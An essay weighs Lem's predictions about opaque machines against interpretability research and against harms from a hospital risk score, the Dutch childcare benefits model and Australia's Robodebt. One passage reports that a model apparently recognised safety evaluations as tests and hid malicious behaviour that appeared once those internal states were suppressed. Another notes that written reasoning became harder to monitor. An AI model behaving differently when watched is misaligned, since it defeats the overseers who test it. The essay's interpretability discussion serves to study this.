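The list contains biochemistry, living cells and solid-state engineering. Besides the single-celled organisms containing iron, Lem suggests colloids, and chemical solutions in which an electric current makes substances settle out and so changes how well the liquid conducts. The cyberneticists who preferred ordinary electronic parts were right, since neural networks run on digital chips that engineers design in minute detail. The chips fit "solid-state engineering" only loosely, because Lem hoped to make useful systems out of "incomprehensible" elements, and each element of a neural network performs school arithmetic. The networks are hard to understand only because of the number of elements and the way training has arranged them.

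Lem was probably too cautious about time as well. He guessed that cybernetics would need another hundred or even a thousand years to match feats of evolution like that of the human sperm cell, whose head contains a "formula" for constructing a person. Nobody has matched that, so the guess is not strictly wrong, but useful machines that nobody designed in detail arrived within sixty years. Lem had ruled out copying evolution by technical means because he expected it to take at least hundreds of thousands of years. Training is faster because the gradient gives a direction of improvement for every weight at once, whereas evolution relies on blind mutations that survive or die out.

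Lem's plainest error is his claim that a black box "cannot be programmed with an algorithm". Training a network is an algorithm, and so is running one. An engineer with the same data, software and random starting weights could in principle repeat the whole process. In his defence, Lem meant a recipe fixed in advance, which nobody gives a language model. Later in the chapter he concedes that the answer depends on the definition, because an algorithm could also be an instruction that feedback rewrites as it runs. He left the earlier claim unchanged, although he also notes that a "relatively simple algorithm" controls learning in a perceptron and that a digital machine can simulate one.

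### Taking a small network apart

In "The Black Box" Lem says that nobody will need to know how such a machine works. In "The Dangers of Electrocracy" he makes the stronger claim that nobody can know. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have tested the stronger claim by trying to work out from a network's weights what procedure it has learned.

The best-known success is the analysis of a small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The network's task was addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the type of network behind chatbots. It received the two numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in its input showed that 7 comes after 6. It then gave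 a score to each of the 113 possible answers.

There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them. They ran through this set 40,000 times, while a setting called weight decay pulled all the weights towards zero. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the sums it had not seen, which means it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

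Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. Write a and b for the two numbers and c for a possible answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The network turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle.
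2. It adds the two angles by means of textbook identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the answer wraps around at 113 automatically.
3. For every possible answer c it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does all this at five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results.

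One frequency would be a poor guide. At k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores almost as well as the right one, but two of the other frequencies count heavily against it. The formula in step 3 gives these scores if all five frequencies have equal weight:

| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer too high by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
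| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nobody had put any trigonometry into the network. To check that the pattern they had found was real, Nanda and colleagues altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 percent, so whatever else the network was computing was noise. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in one frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula did not change the network's accuracy.

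People found the algorithm this network uses, so Lem's "no one can know it" is not true of every machine that learns. A follow-up study, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), calls the algorithm "completely understandable". Researchers have since begun to use the explanation to design networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks altered to have less freedom to memorise, which researchers expected would make them go straight to the circular solution.

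The example also counts against Lem's recommendation to judge a machine only by its answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular procedure took shape between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the network's performance on unseen sums hardly changed. An observer who saw only the inputs and outputs would have concluded that nothing was happening.

But this was a favourable case. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and it covers one small network with one task. The task has a short mathematical description, which may be why more than 200,000 weights could be reduced to a few lines of trigonometry. Nobody has a comparable description of how to write a good letter or summarise a contract, and there may not be one.

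### What researchers can see in large models

For large models the results are much patchier. Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because its neurons were hard to interpret, they trained a substitute network that imitates part of its computation with 30 million "features". Most features are inactive at any moment, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. They then traced how features influenced one another between the prompt and the answer.

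In one test the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin. To check the trace, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. In another test the model wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined.

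They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small fraction of the mechanism. The substitute does not fully match the original, so the researchers make up the difference with error terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words, without explaining them.

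Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how small changes in a model's internal state affect the words it produces later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The resulting method, the Jacobian lens, turns an internal state into a ranked list of words that the state tends to bring about. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

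The lens works with single vocabulary items, so it misses concepts that take several, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. Most of the model's internal features lie outside the states the lens picks out. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, these states play no part in most of what a language model does, such as producing grammatical sentences or recalling simple facts.

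Lem's jumper partly fits this picture, because most of the computation never takes a form that the model could put into words. But Lem also thought an efficient machine would have no use for anything verbal, and the experiments count against that. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the states closest to words, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. So at least in these models, something close to verbalising seems to help with the kind of work for which Lem wanted an amplifier.

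Some recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives overseers an easier way to inspect them. These steps are an incomplete guide, because a network also does a lot of computation between one word and the next. Reading them may also be getting less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

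Large models are therefore no longer complete black boxes, but they are far from transparent. Mattioli and colleagues mention an older scheme by the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a theory develops from a black box into a grey box, with some visible structure, and finally into a glass box. In this scheme, Claude 3.5 Haiku is at best a grey box with little of its structure visible. None of this research shows that a full explanation of a large model is impossible, or that one will ever be short enough to be useful.

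### Unread and unreadable

Later in the chapter Lem gives a better argument for impossibility than the bare assertion in "The Dangers of Electrocracy". He imagines a machine that produces a theory of society as a set of equations with a huge number of variables. The equations are complete, but too large for a human to memorize, and each simplified version loses some of the content and is still too hard. Lem compares this to a sage who brings a curious king a library on the backs of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few big books carried by a slave, and even these are too much for the king. On this view, whether people can understand a theory depends on its length, so the trigonometric network was small enough to understand, but a large language model might not be.

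Mathematicians have recently had to consider the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours, that it runs to 166 pages with 616,000 lines of computer-checked code, and that nobody was publicly known to have read all of it at the time of writing. Gamburd distinguishes a proof that people have not read from one that they could not read in a lifetime. The OpenAI proof is presumably the first kind. He expects the second kind before long, because training rewards proofs for passing the automatic check, not for being readable.

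Gamburd is writing about what machines produce, and a machine that nobody understands could still produce a legible proof. But he distinguishes unread proofs from unreadable ones, and Lem blurred that distinction. Unread proofs correspond to the case of Lem's designer, who does not look because he already has the result. Wolfgang Haken, who used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, had the same attitude. Gamburd recounts that Haken told a congress two years later that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Unreadable proofs, which so far are only a prediction, correspond to the king's library.

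The obstacle to understanding large networks is at present mostly effort and method, which is closer to "The Black Box" than to "The Dangers of Electrocracy". But Lem was wrong to think that this understanding would be unnecessary, although companies can sell a product without it. They put language models to work in more and more places while most of the mechanisms remained unknown, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, and customers bought them without an explanation. The same researchers call this situation "increasingly unsatisfactory" and want to understand the models in order to judge their fitness for purpose.

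People responsible for a model's safety have good reason to want to see inside it, since its answers can mislead those who test it. Gurnee and colleagues found that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's readout of the model's internal states during safety evaluations, which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When they suppressed those states, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the test had not revealed. An engineer who cared only about results would have passed the model. Lem's expectation that users would not mind the opacity therefore holds up fairly well for ordinary customers but badly for the people responsible for safety.

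### Is the black box a myth?

Offert and Dhaliwal, who work in the humanities, think it is a mistake to call AI models black boxes. They trace the habit to cybernetics and consider the phrase very far from the truth. They argue that each new model is built on a long line of known designs, and that many contain parts of earlier models or whole ones. In their view, people who believe in the black box conclude that they can understand a system from its inputs and outputs, and end up with folk theories that seem to work but have no connection with the technology. They also think the phrase serves several groups, because companies like their products to seem powerful and mysterious, critics like to have something alarming to criticise, and researchers who sell explanations need something to explain.

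This complaint is fair when applied to Lem's more extravagant wording, such as his claim that people would not have "the faintest idea" of the inner workings of an intelligence amplifier. The makers of a neural network know its architecture, its training procedure and, usually, its training data. The advice not to rely on inputs and outputs alone also fits the modular addition network, where the important change was not visible from outside.

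It does not refute the forecast. Offert and Dhaliwal grant that there is "no easy way to infer" from a network's weights what the model does, and learned opacity requires nothing more. An engineer can know the complete history of a design, including every earlier model that went into it, and still be unable to explain a particular answer. Similarly, a biologist who knows how the brain evolved cannot tell why somebody chose a particular word. Companies may profit from an air of mystery, but the figure of a quarter of the prompts comes from researchers who were trying to dispel it, at a company that would have gained a selling point if they had done better.

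*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) raises a different objection, that users of the metaphor confuse how a system works with what is at stake in it. On this view, they assume that the politics must be hidden inside the machine, so they ask for access to the code and overlook how people already judge and respond to algorithms without seeing any code. This doesn't affect the first claim, because a network can be opaque whether or not opening it would help anyone politically. Lem's steel mill gives the objection some support, since the workers know what has happened to them when the machine lays them off. But they would still need some account of how the machine works to find out whether it had chosen them for an illegal reason.

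## A hospital risk score: acting on correlations without knowing causes

Lem's second claim was that a regulator would use correlations blindly and do harm that nobody in charge noticed. Whether he was right also depends on what people can find out about a machine they do not understand. A score that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care is a well-documented test.

### The tooth-decay medicine

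Lem argued for the claim with an invented story in "The Dangers of Electrocracy":

1. The ruling machine is trying to slow population growth, which threatens the standard of living, and its human advisers have already blocked its more direct attempts.
2. The machine detects that births fall where people use a certain medicine against tooth decay.
3. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that does nothing to fertility by itself. It lowers fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a remedy that many men take for baldness. Neither the machine nor anyone else knows this.
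4. The machine reports the correlation to its advisers, who test the medicine on animals. Animals take nothing for baldness, so the advisers find no effect on fertility.
5. The machine promotes the medicine in every way it can. Both mutations spread through the population and meet more and more often, and births decline.

The machine is built to announce the changes it intends, and its silence about genes does not break that rule, because it has no information about them. Lem writes that "it will not know itself what exactly it is doing", because it only looks for correlations among millions of social phenomena and uses the ones that help. He insists that it is not cunning or an "electronic Satan". He admits that the example is crude but thinks it is not improbable, and points to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it.

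The correlation in this story is causal. The medicine reduces births through a mechanism nobody has discovered, and the machine achieves its goal. Lem worries that a machine can succeed by its own measure while harming people in ways the measure leaves out.

### What the score decided

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their regular doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

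In the health system they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received some background information and was asked to consider enrolling them.

The best candidates for such a programme are the patients whose health it would improve most. Identifying them is a difficult causal question, because the answer depends on how each patient would do with and without the extra care. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, so developers only had to predict needs. Because medical need is hard to measure and insurers already have exact records of what they pay, the developers used cost as a proxy for need. The software took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and predicted the patient's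 total medical costs in the next.

The choice was reasonable, because sicker people cost more on average and one aim of the programmes was to save money. But costs depend on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are.

Suppose Ann and Beth both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure, all equally severe. Ann sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Beth lives far from the hospital and cannot easily take time off work, so she misses appointments and her care costs $7,000. A program predicts that each will cost the same again next year, and everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 gets a nurse, so Ann gets one and Beth does not. A year later, their bills come to $12,000 and $7,000, and anyone who checks the predictions against them will conclude that the program works perfectly. If it had predicted the number of serious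 illnesses instead, both women would have had a score of four.

### What the researchers found

Obermeyer and colleagues studied data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White at a large academic hospital. All the patients had insurance. The software did not use race as an input.

They asked whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups. In symbols, the test is

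E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

where R is the score, Y is some outcome, and E[Y | R, White] is the average of that outcome among White patients with that score. Slides on the website of the insurer SCAN Health Plan express the principle more simply: people with the same score should have the same needs.

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores.

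Both results follow from a gap in spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicted costs accurately was bound to rank them below White patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the gap, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they could not separate these with their data.

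The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places this affected. In the group above the 97th percentile, they replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff, until the patients near the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This figure is often quoted, but no real program could be expected to reach it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the software was meant to predict.

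A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, that differed only in the quantity they predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Quantity the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
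|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar on the first two measures, and a buyer could have defended choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients in the group that qualified automatically was nearly twice as high under one model as under another.

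The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million people. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the developers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The study measured who qualified for help. It did not track how many of the patients who missed out became sicker as a result, so the size of the harm to their health is unknown.

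### How closely it fits Lem's story

This is largely the mechanism Lem described. A machine used statistical connections that nobody needed to understand, and people were harmed although no one intended it. His prediction that warning signs would be missing also holds up, at least for a while. The industry judged these products by how well they predicted costs, and the Society of Actuaries did the same when it compared ten leading ones. By that measure the software looked sound, and it would have continued to do so however many sick patients it passed over.

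The hospital software also did its damage while performing a single administrative task, the kind of job for which Lem accepted black boxes. He thought they could do harm even there. He wrote that the regulator of one steel mill would not know when it was acting harmfully or towards whom, and that nobody could expect it to report the harm, just as the hospital software gave no warning of the harm it did.

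The case also differs from Lem's story in that people chose the proxy. Lem's machine finds the tooth-decay medicine by itself among countless possible connections, so there is nobody to ask why it picked that one. The risk score predicted costs because a company had decided it should, and the company could change that decision. The software did find its own patterns in the insurance claims, but these were not the main source of the trouble.

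The hospital software also only made predictions, whereas Lem's machine intervenes. A correlation can be good enough for prediction but useless or dangerous as a guide to intervention. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a model of stroke risk in which sinusitis, accidental injury and screening for colon cancer were significant predictors. These identify people who use a lot of health care and have nothing to do with strokes. A hospital might still use such a model to predict who will have a stroke, though it would probably do worse for people who rarely see a doctor. A machine like Lem's, told to reduce strokes, might try to cut back on cancer screening because screening is correlated with them.

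Outsiders detected the fault in the hospital software by comparing its scores with medical records. They could do this even if the program was opaque in Lem's sense, because the comparison didn't require seeing inside it. To explain the fault, Obermeyer and colleagues also needed the program's inputs and knowledge of what it was built to predict. They describe having this information as unusual, since most researchers who study commercial algorithms have to guess. Without it, they could still have shown that Black patients were sicker at equal scores, but it would have been harder to work out why and what to change.

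Lem's advisers are in almost the reverse position. They have the revealing figure from the start, because the machine reports that births fall where people take the medicine. They dismiss it after an experiment on the wrong subjects, though experiments are normally the better way to find causes. If they had trusted the plain comparison between people who took the medicine and those who did not, they might have stopped the machine without understanding any genetics.

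Replacing the target removed most of the bias, as the manufacturer measured it, and nobody first had to find out why Black patients received less care. This is the most encouraging difference from Lem's story. The new target is still a proxy, though, because a count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have illnesses that no one has recorded. In the invented example, Beth might have a fifth illness that is missing from her file.

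### Rules and audits since 2019

American regulators have since acted on the problem in two ways, and in 2026 they largely abandoned one of them.

The first is a ban on discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools", set out in a 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule's description of these tools, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, includes risk prediction and the allocation of resources, so the rule appears to cover a score like the one in the study. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* that the rule does not cover software for billing or for scheduling patients. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. According to the Federal Register (2026), the other provisions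 remain in force, and the section on decision tools is not among those the court removed.

The second is disclosure. In 2023 ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, required developers to provide information about their predictive tools. This included how to use a tool, its known risks and how the developer maintains it, according to Healthcare Dive. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels in a letter about ONC's plan to abolish them. The American Hospital Association also asked ONC to keep the requirement, as TechTarget reported in *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

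ONC's final rule, published in October 2026, abolished the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, but kept many of the other requirements ONC had planned to drop. The change takes effect at the end of December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out that developers may still have obligations under their contracts, nondiscrimination law and Food and Drug Administration rules. Hospitals therefore remain responsible for discriminatory tools, which they generally buy from others, but lose a source of information about them.

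A model card might not have exposed the fault in the risk score. Predicting costs was normal in the industry, and published evaluations said so openly. A comparison between the scores and patients' health was missing, and hospitals still have no standard way to make one. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether a model in use leads to biased results.

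*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) considers who in a health system could have noticed the bias. It suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would affect a prediction of costs, that compliance staff may not have known how to audit for it, and that doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. It also describes the finding as limited to one medical centre, which overlooks the manufacturer's national check. The suggestion about doctors fits the original data, in which doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent that Obermeyer and colleagues would have expected from a random draw among people with the same scores.

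### Harms that are harder to trace

Other faults researchers have reported in medical prediction tools were also fairly easy to detect once someone looked. The stroke model's list of predictors was enough to raise suspicion. The 2024 study of readmission models mentions other faults, including predictions of death in intensive care and of asthma attacks that were less accurate for poorer patients. Researchers found those by comparing richer and poorer patients, and people already had reasons to worry about differences between these groups.

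The harm from Lem's tooth-decay medicine would be much harder to trace, even with complete records. An investigator who suspected a harmful combination among 1,000 medicines would have 499,500 pairs to compare. The mutations are inherited, so the infertile couples might never have taken either medicine themselves, and the investigator would need their parents' prescriptions too.

The published cases cannot show how common such harms are, because researchers can report only the ones they have traced. An audit by race or income would miss people nobody had thought of as a group, such as those whose mothers took one medicine and whose fathers took another. On this part of the claim, the hospital score shows only that some harms are much easier to find than Lem imagined.

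## Two welfare systems: who kept people in the dark

Nobody hid the harm done by the hospital software, because nobody knew of it. Lem's third claim, cryptocracy, is that a machine in charge of a society would tend to leave people uninformed because they are easier to regulate that way. In two welfare systems, one Dutch and one Australian, people went uninformed for years, and official inquiries have since established a good deal about who withheld what.

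### The chemical in the drinking water

As its first plan against population growth, the ruling machine decides to put tiny doses of a chemical into the whole country's drinking water. According to a report the machine received, the chemical does no harm to health but slows ovulation, so a woman who takes it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred.

The plan depends on secrecy, because if people found out, many would drink from rivers or wells and births would rise again. Lem writes that the machine can either inform society and meet with opposition, or say nothing and preserve the balance "for the common good". This illustrates his first reason for expecting cryptocracy, which is that some measures work only on people who do not know about them.

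His second reason, that a regulator gives each part of a system only the knowledge its task requires, applies even to measures that nobody would resist. A regulator that has to avoid resistance will hide only what people would try to evade, while one that rations knowledge will leave people ignorant even of things it could safely tell them, because it gains nothing by telling them. Lem's theory differs from the ordinary observation that governments hide their mistakes, because neither reason requires anyone to have a guilty secret.

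### A score for every application

The Dutch government refunds part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. The refund is up to 96 percent for poor families and a third for rich ones. The tax authorities, who run the scheme, pay in advance and settle the exact amount later, so a family may have to return some of the money. About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

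In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked, mostly from an investigation that the data protection authority published in July 2020:

1. The model compared each application or renewal with several dozen risk factors.
2. Each factor that applied added one or more points, depending on its weight.
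3. The sum of the points was the risk score.
4. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to an official for manual review, and the family's payments stopped at once.

In symbols, the score is

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is 1 if a factor applies and 0 if it does not, and w is the number of points for that factor.

The developers had built the model by comparing past applications that turned out correct with those that did not. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The model also contained a self-learning algorithm, which could change how it worked as experience accumulated, without a programmer writing the change.

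One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Suppose that lacking Dutch citizenship added 3 points, and that every application with 20 points or more went to an official. Two families submit the same paperwork, and each scores 18 on the other factors. The Dutch family gets its money automatically. The foreign family scores 21 and gets nothing until an official has looked at the file. (The numbers are invented, but the model added up points in this way.) The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This defence fails because a question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality, even though the model did not distinguish one foreign nationality from another.

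A model that learns from past decisions can also make a suspicion look like a fact. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applications, with 100 errors in each group. Officials check 100 Dutch and 400 foreign files, chosen at random, and find about 10 errors in the Dutch files and 40 in the foreign ones. If the developers treat every unchecked file as correct, the model will learn that foreign applications are wrong four times as often. Amnesty International describes this kind of amplification as a general risk of self-learning systems. Dutch officials did check unevenly. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

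### What officials and parents knew

The official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The tax authorities did not tell parents that an algorithm had selected their application, which risk factors it used or how they had scored. When parents asked which details were wrong or what evidence was missing, they often got no answer.

The bodies supervising the tax authorities did little better. The National Ombudsman criticised their treatment of parents in 2017 but could not uncover how the model used nationality. The data protection authority established this only in 2020, seven years after the model's introduction, and said the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, also found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to a press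 article in the AI Incident Database.

The reviewing official is a good example of Lem's second reason. Officials could review a file without knowing why the model had picked it, so the system left the reason out. It could easily have supplied it, since a score made by adding points can be explained by listing the factors that applied and the points for each. Amnesty International calls the model a black box because its users could not see its inputs or workings. This is a much weaker sense than Lem's, in which the designer doesn't understand the device either. The self-learning part may have made the choice of weights hard to justify, but several dozen weights fit on a sheet of paper. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy accounted for most of it here and scale for little.

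Lem's first reason applies to part of what the tax authorities withheld. A fraud detector may well work worse once its criteria are public, because people who know which answers attract points can change theirs. Cheats who adjusted their forms would be like Lem's citizens going to the river for water. But this is no reason to hide from a parent that a signature is missing. A system for correcting errors ought to work better if it tells people what their errors are. Silence about those errors defeated the official purpose of the checks, and Lem's theory of efficient regulation does not explain it.

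### The score and the law

The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the rules determined how much a family could lose. The tax authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, and stop future payments, over one missing signature on the childcare contract or one late payment of the parents' own share. Poorer families had received more, so they owed more, and the total easily reached tens of thousands of euros.

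Another rule applied to parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Amnesty International calculates that a single parent with two children and a full-time minimum-wage job could receive more than €3,000 a month, and so pass the €10,000 mark within four months.

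Dutch policy on benefit fraud was severe before the model existed. Politicians had been tightening the rules since the 1980s and 1990s, and from 2011 the government pursued childcare fraud with particular harshness. The tax authorities also had to show that their new detection methods paid for themselves, which gave them a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was correct. Some of the discrimination came from officials rather than the software, as when they searched their databases for Ghanaians.

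We can roughly separate the causes by imagining a change to one at a time. If officials had chosen the same number of families by lottery and applied the same rules, they would still have ruined people over trivial mistakes, but the selection would not have disadvantaged foreigners. If they had kept the model and applied mild rules, the foreign family in the example would only have had to send in a signature and wait for its money. So the law and the campaign against fraud explain most of the harm's severity, and the model explains some of its unequal distribution. The evidence does not allow a more exact division. Amnesty International also does not attribute all the harm to the model.

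The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each, a total of at least €570 million. Complex procedures and changing political demands hampered the repayments, and in October 2021 the responsible state secretary warned that settling the cases could still take a very long time.

The data protection authority fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for how they handled nationality data. One offence concerned Dutch citizens' second nationality, which has no bearing on the right to the benefit. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the tax authorities should have deleted this information in January 2014 but kept using it. In its annual report for 2023, the authority complained that "very little has changed" and that government bodies still widely used algorithms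 that discriminate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Robodebt: dividing by 26

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt needed no learned model. The Department of Human Services developed it in late 2014 and early 2015 to recover benefits from people suspected of declaring too little income from work. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the procedure:

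1. The department took a person's total earnings for the year from tax records.
2. It divided the total by 26, the number of fortnights in a year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings.
5. If the person could not prove it, the department demanded repayment.

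Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then lose their job and live on benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring no earnings during that time.

| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
|---|---|---|
| On benefit | no | yes |
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings declared for the benefit | none required | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
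| Apparently undeclared | – | A$1,000 |

The calculation makes it look as if the person hid 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000. The resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (These rates are invented to keep the sum simple.) Someone with no earnings is entitled to the full A$600, while someone who earns A$1,000 is entitled to A$600 − 0.5 × A$800 = A$200. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

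Averaging is reliable only when pay is steady, and many people on benefits have earnings that vary widely from one fortnight to the next. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the method was inaccurate and did not follow the calculation required by law. People could in principle correct the error at step 4. But the scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have had to find payslips from five years earlier.

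According to The New Daily (2023), the Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through Robodebt, an average of about A$2,000 each. It settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* when he published the findings.

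### The legal advice

By the end of 2016 critics were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful, but officials concealed that government lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began.

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, obtained legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the legal problem nor the use of averaging. The Royal Commission found that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet about what it was approving.

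The second concealment came in 2017, after public criticism led the Commonwealth Ombudsman to investigate. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's account of the Royal Commission's findings, an official did not mention the 2014 advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff that January. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that it concerned an earlier, different proposal. Officials deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the explanation was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it.

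It continued until 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found that aspects of the averaging broke the law. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, debts based only on averaging ended that November. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis.

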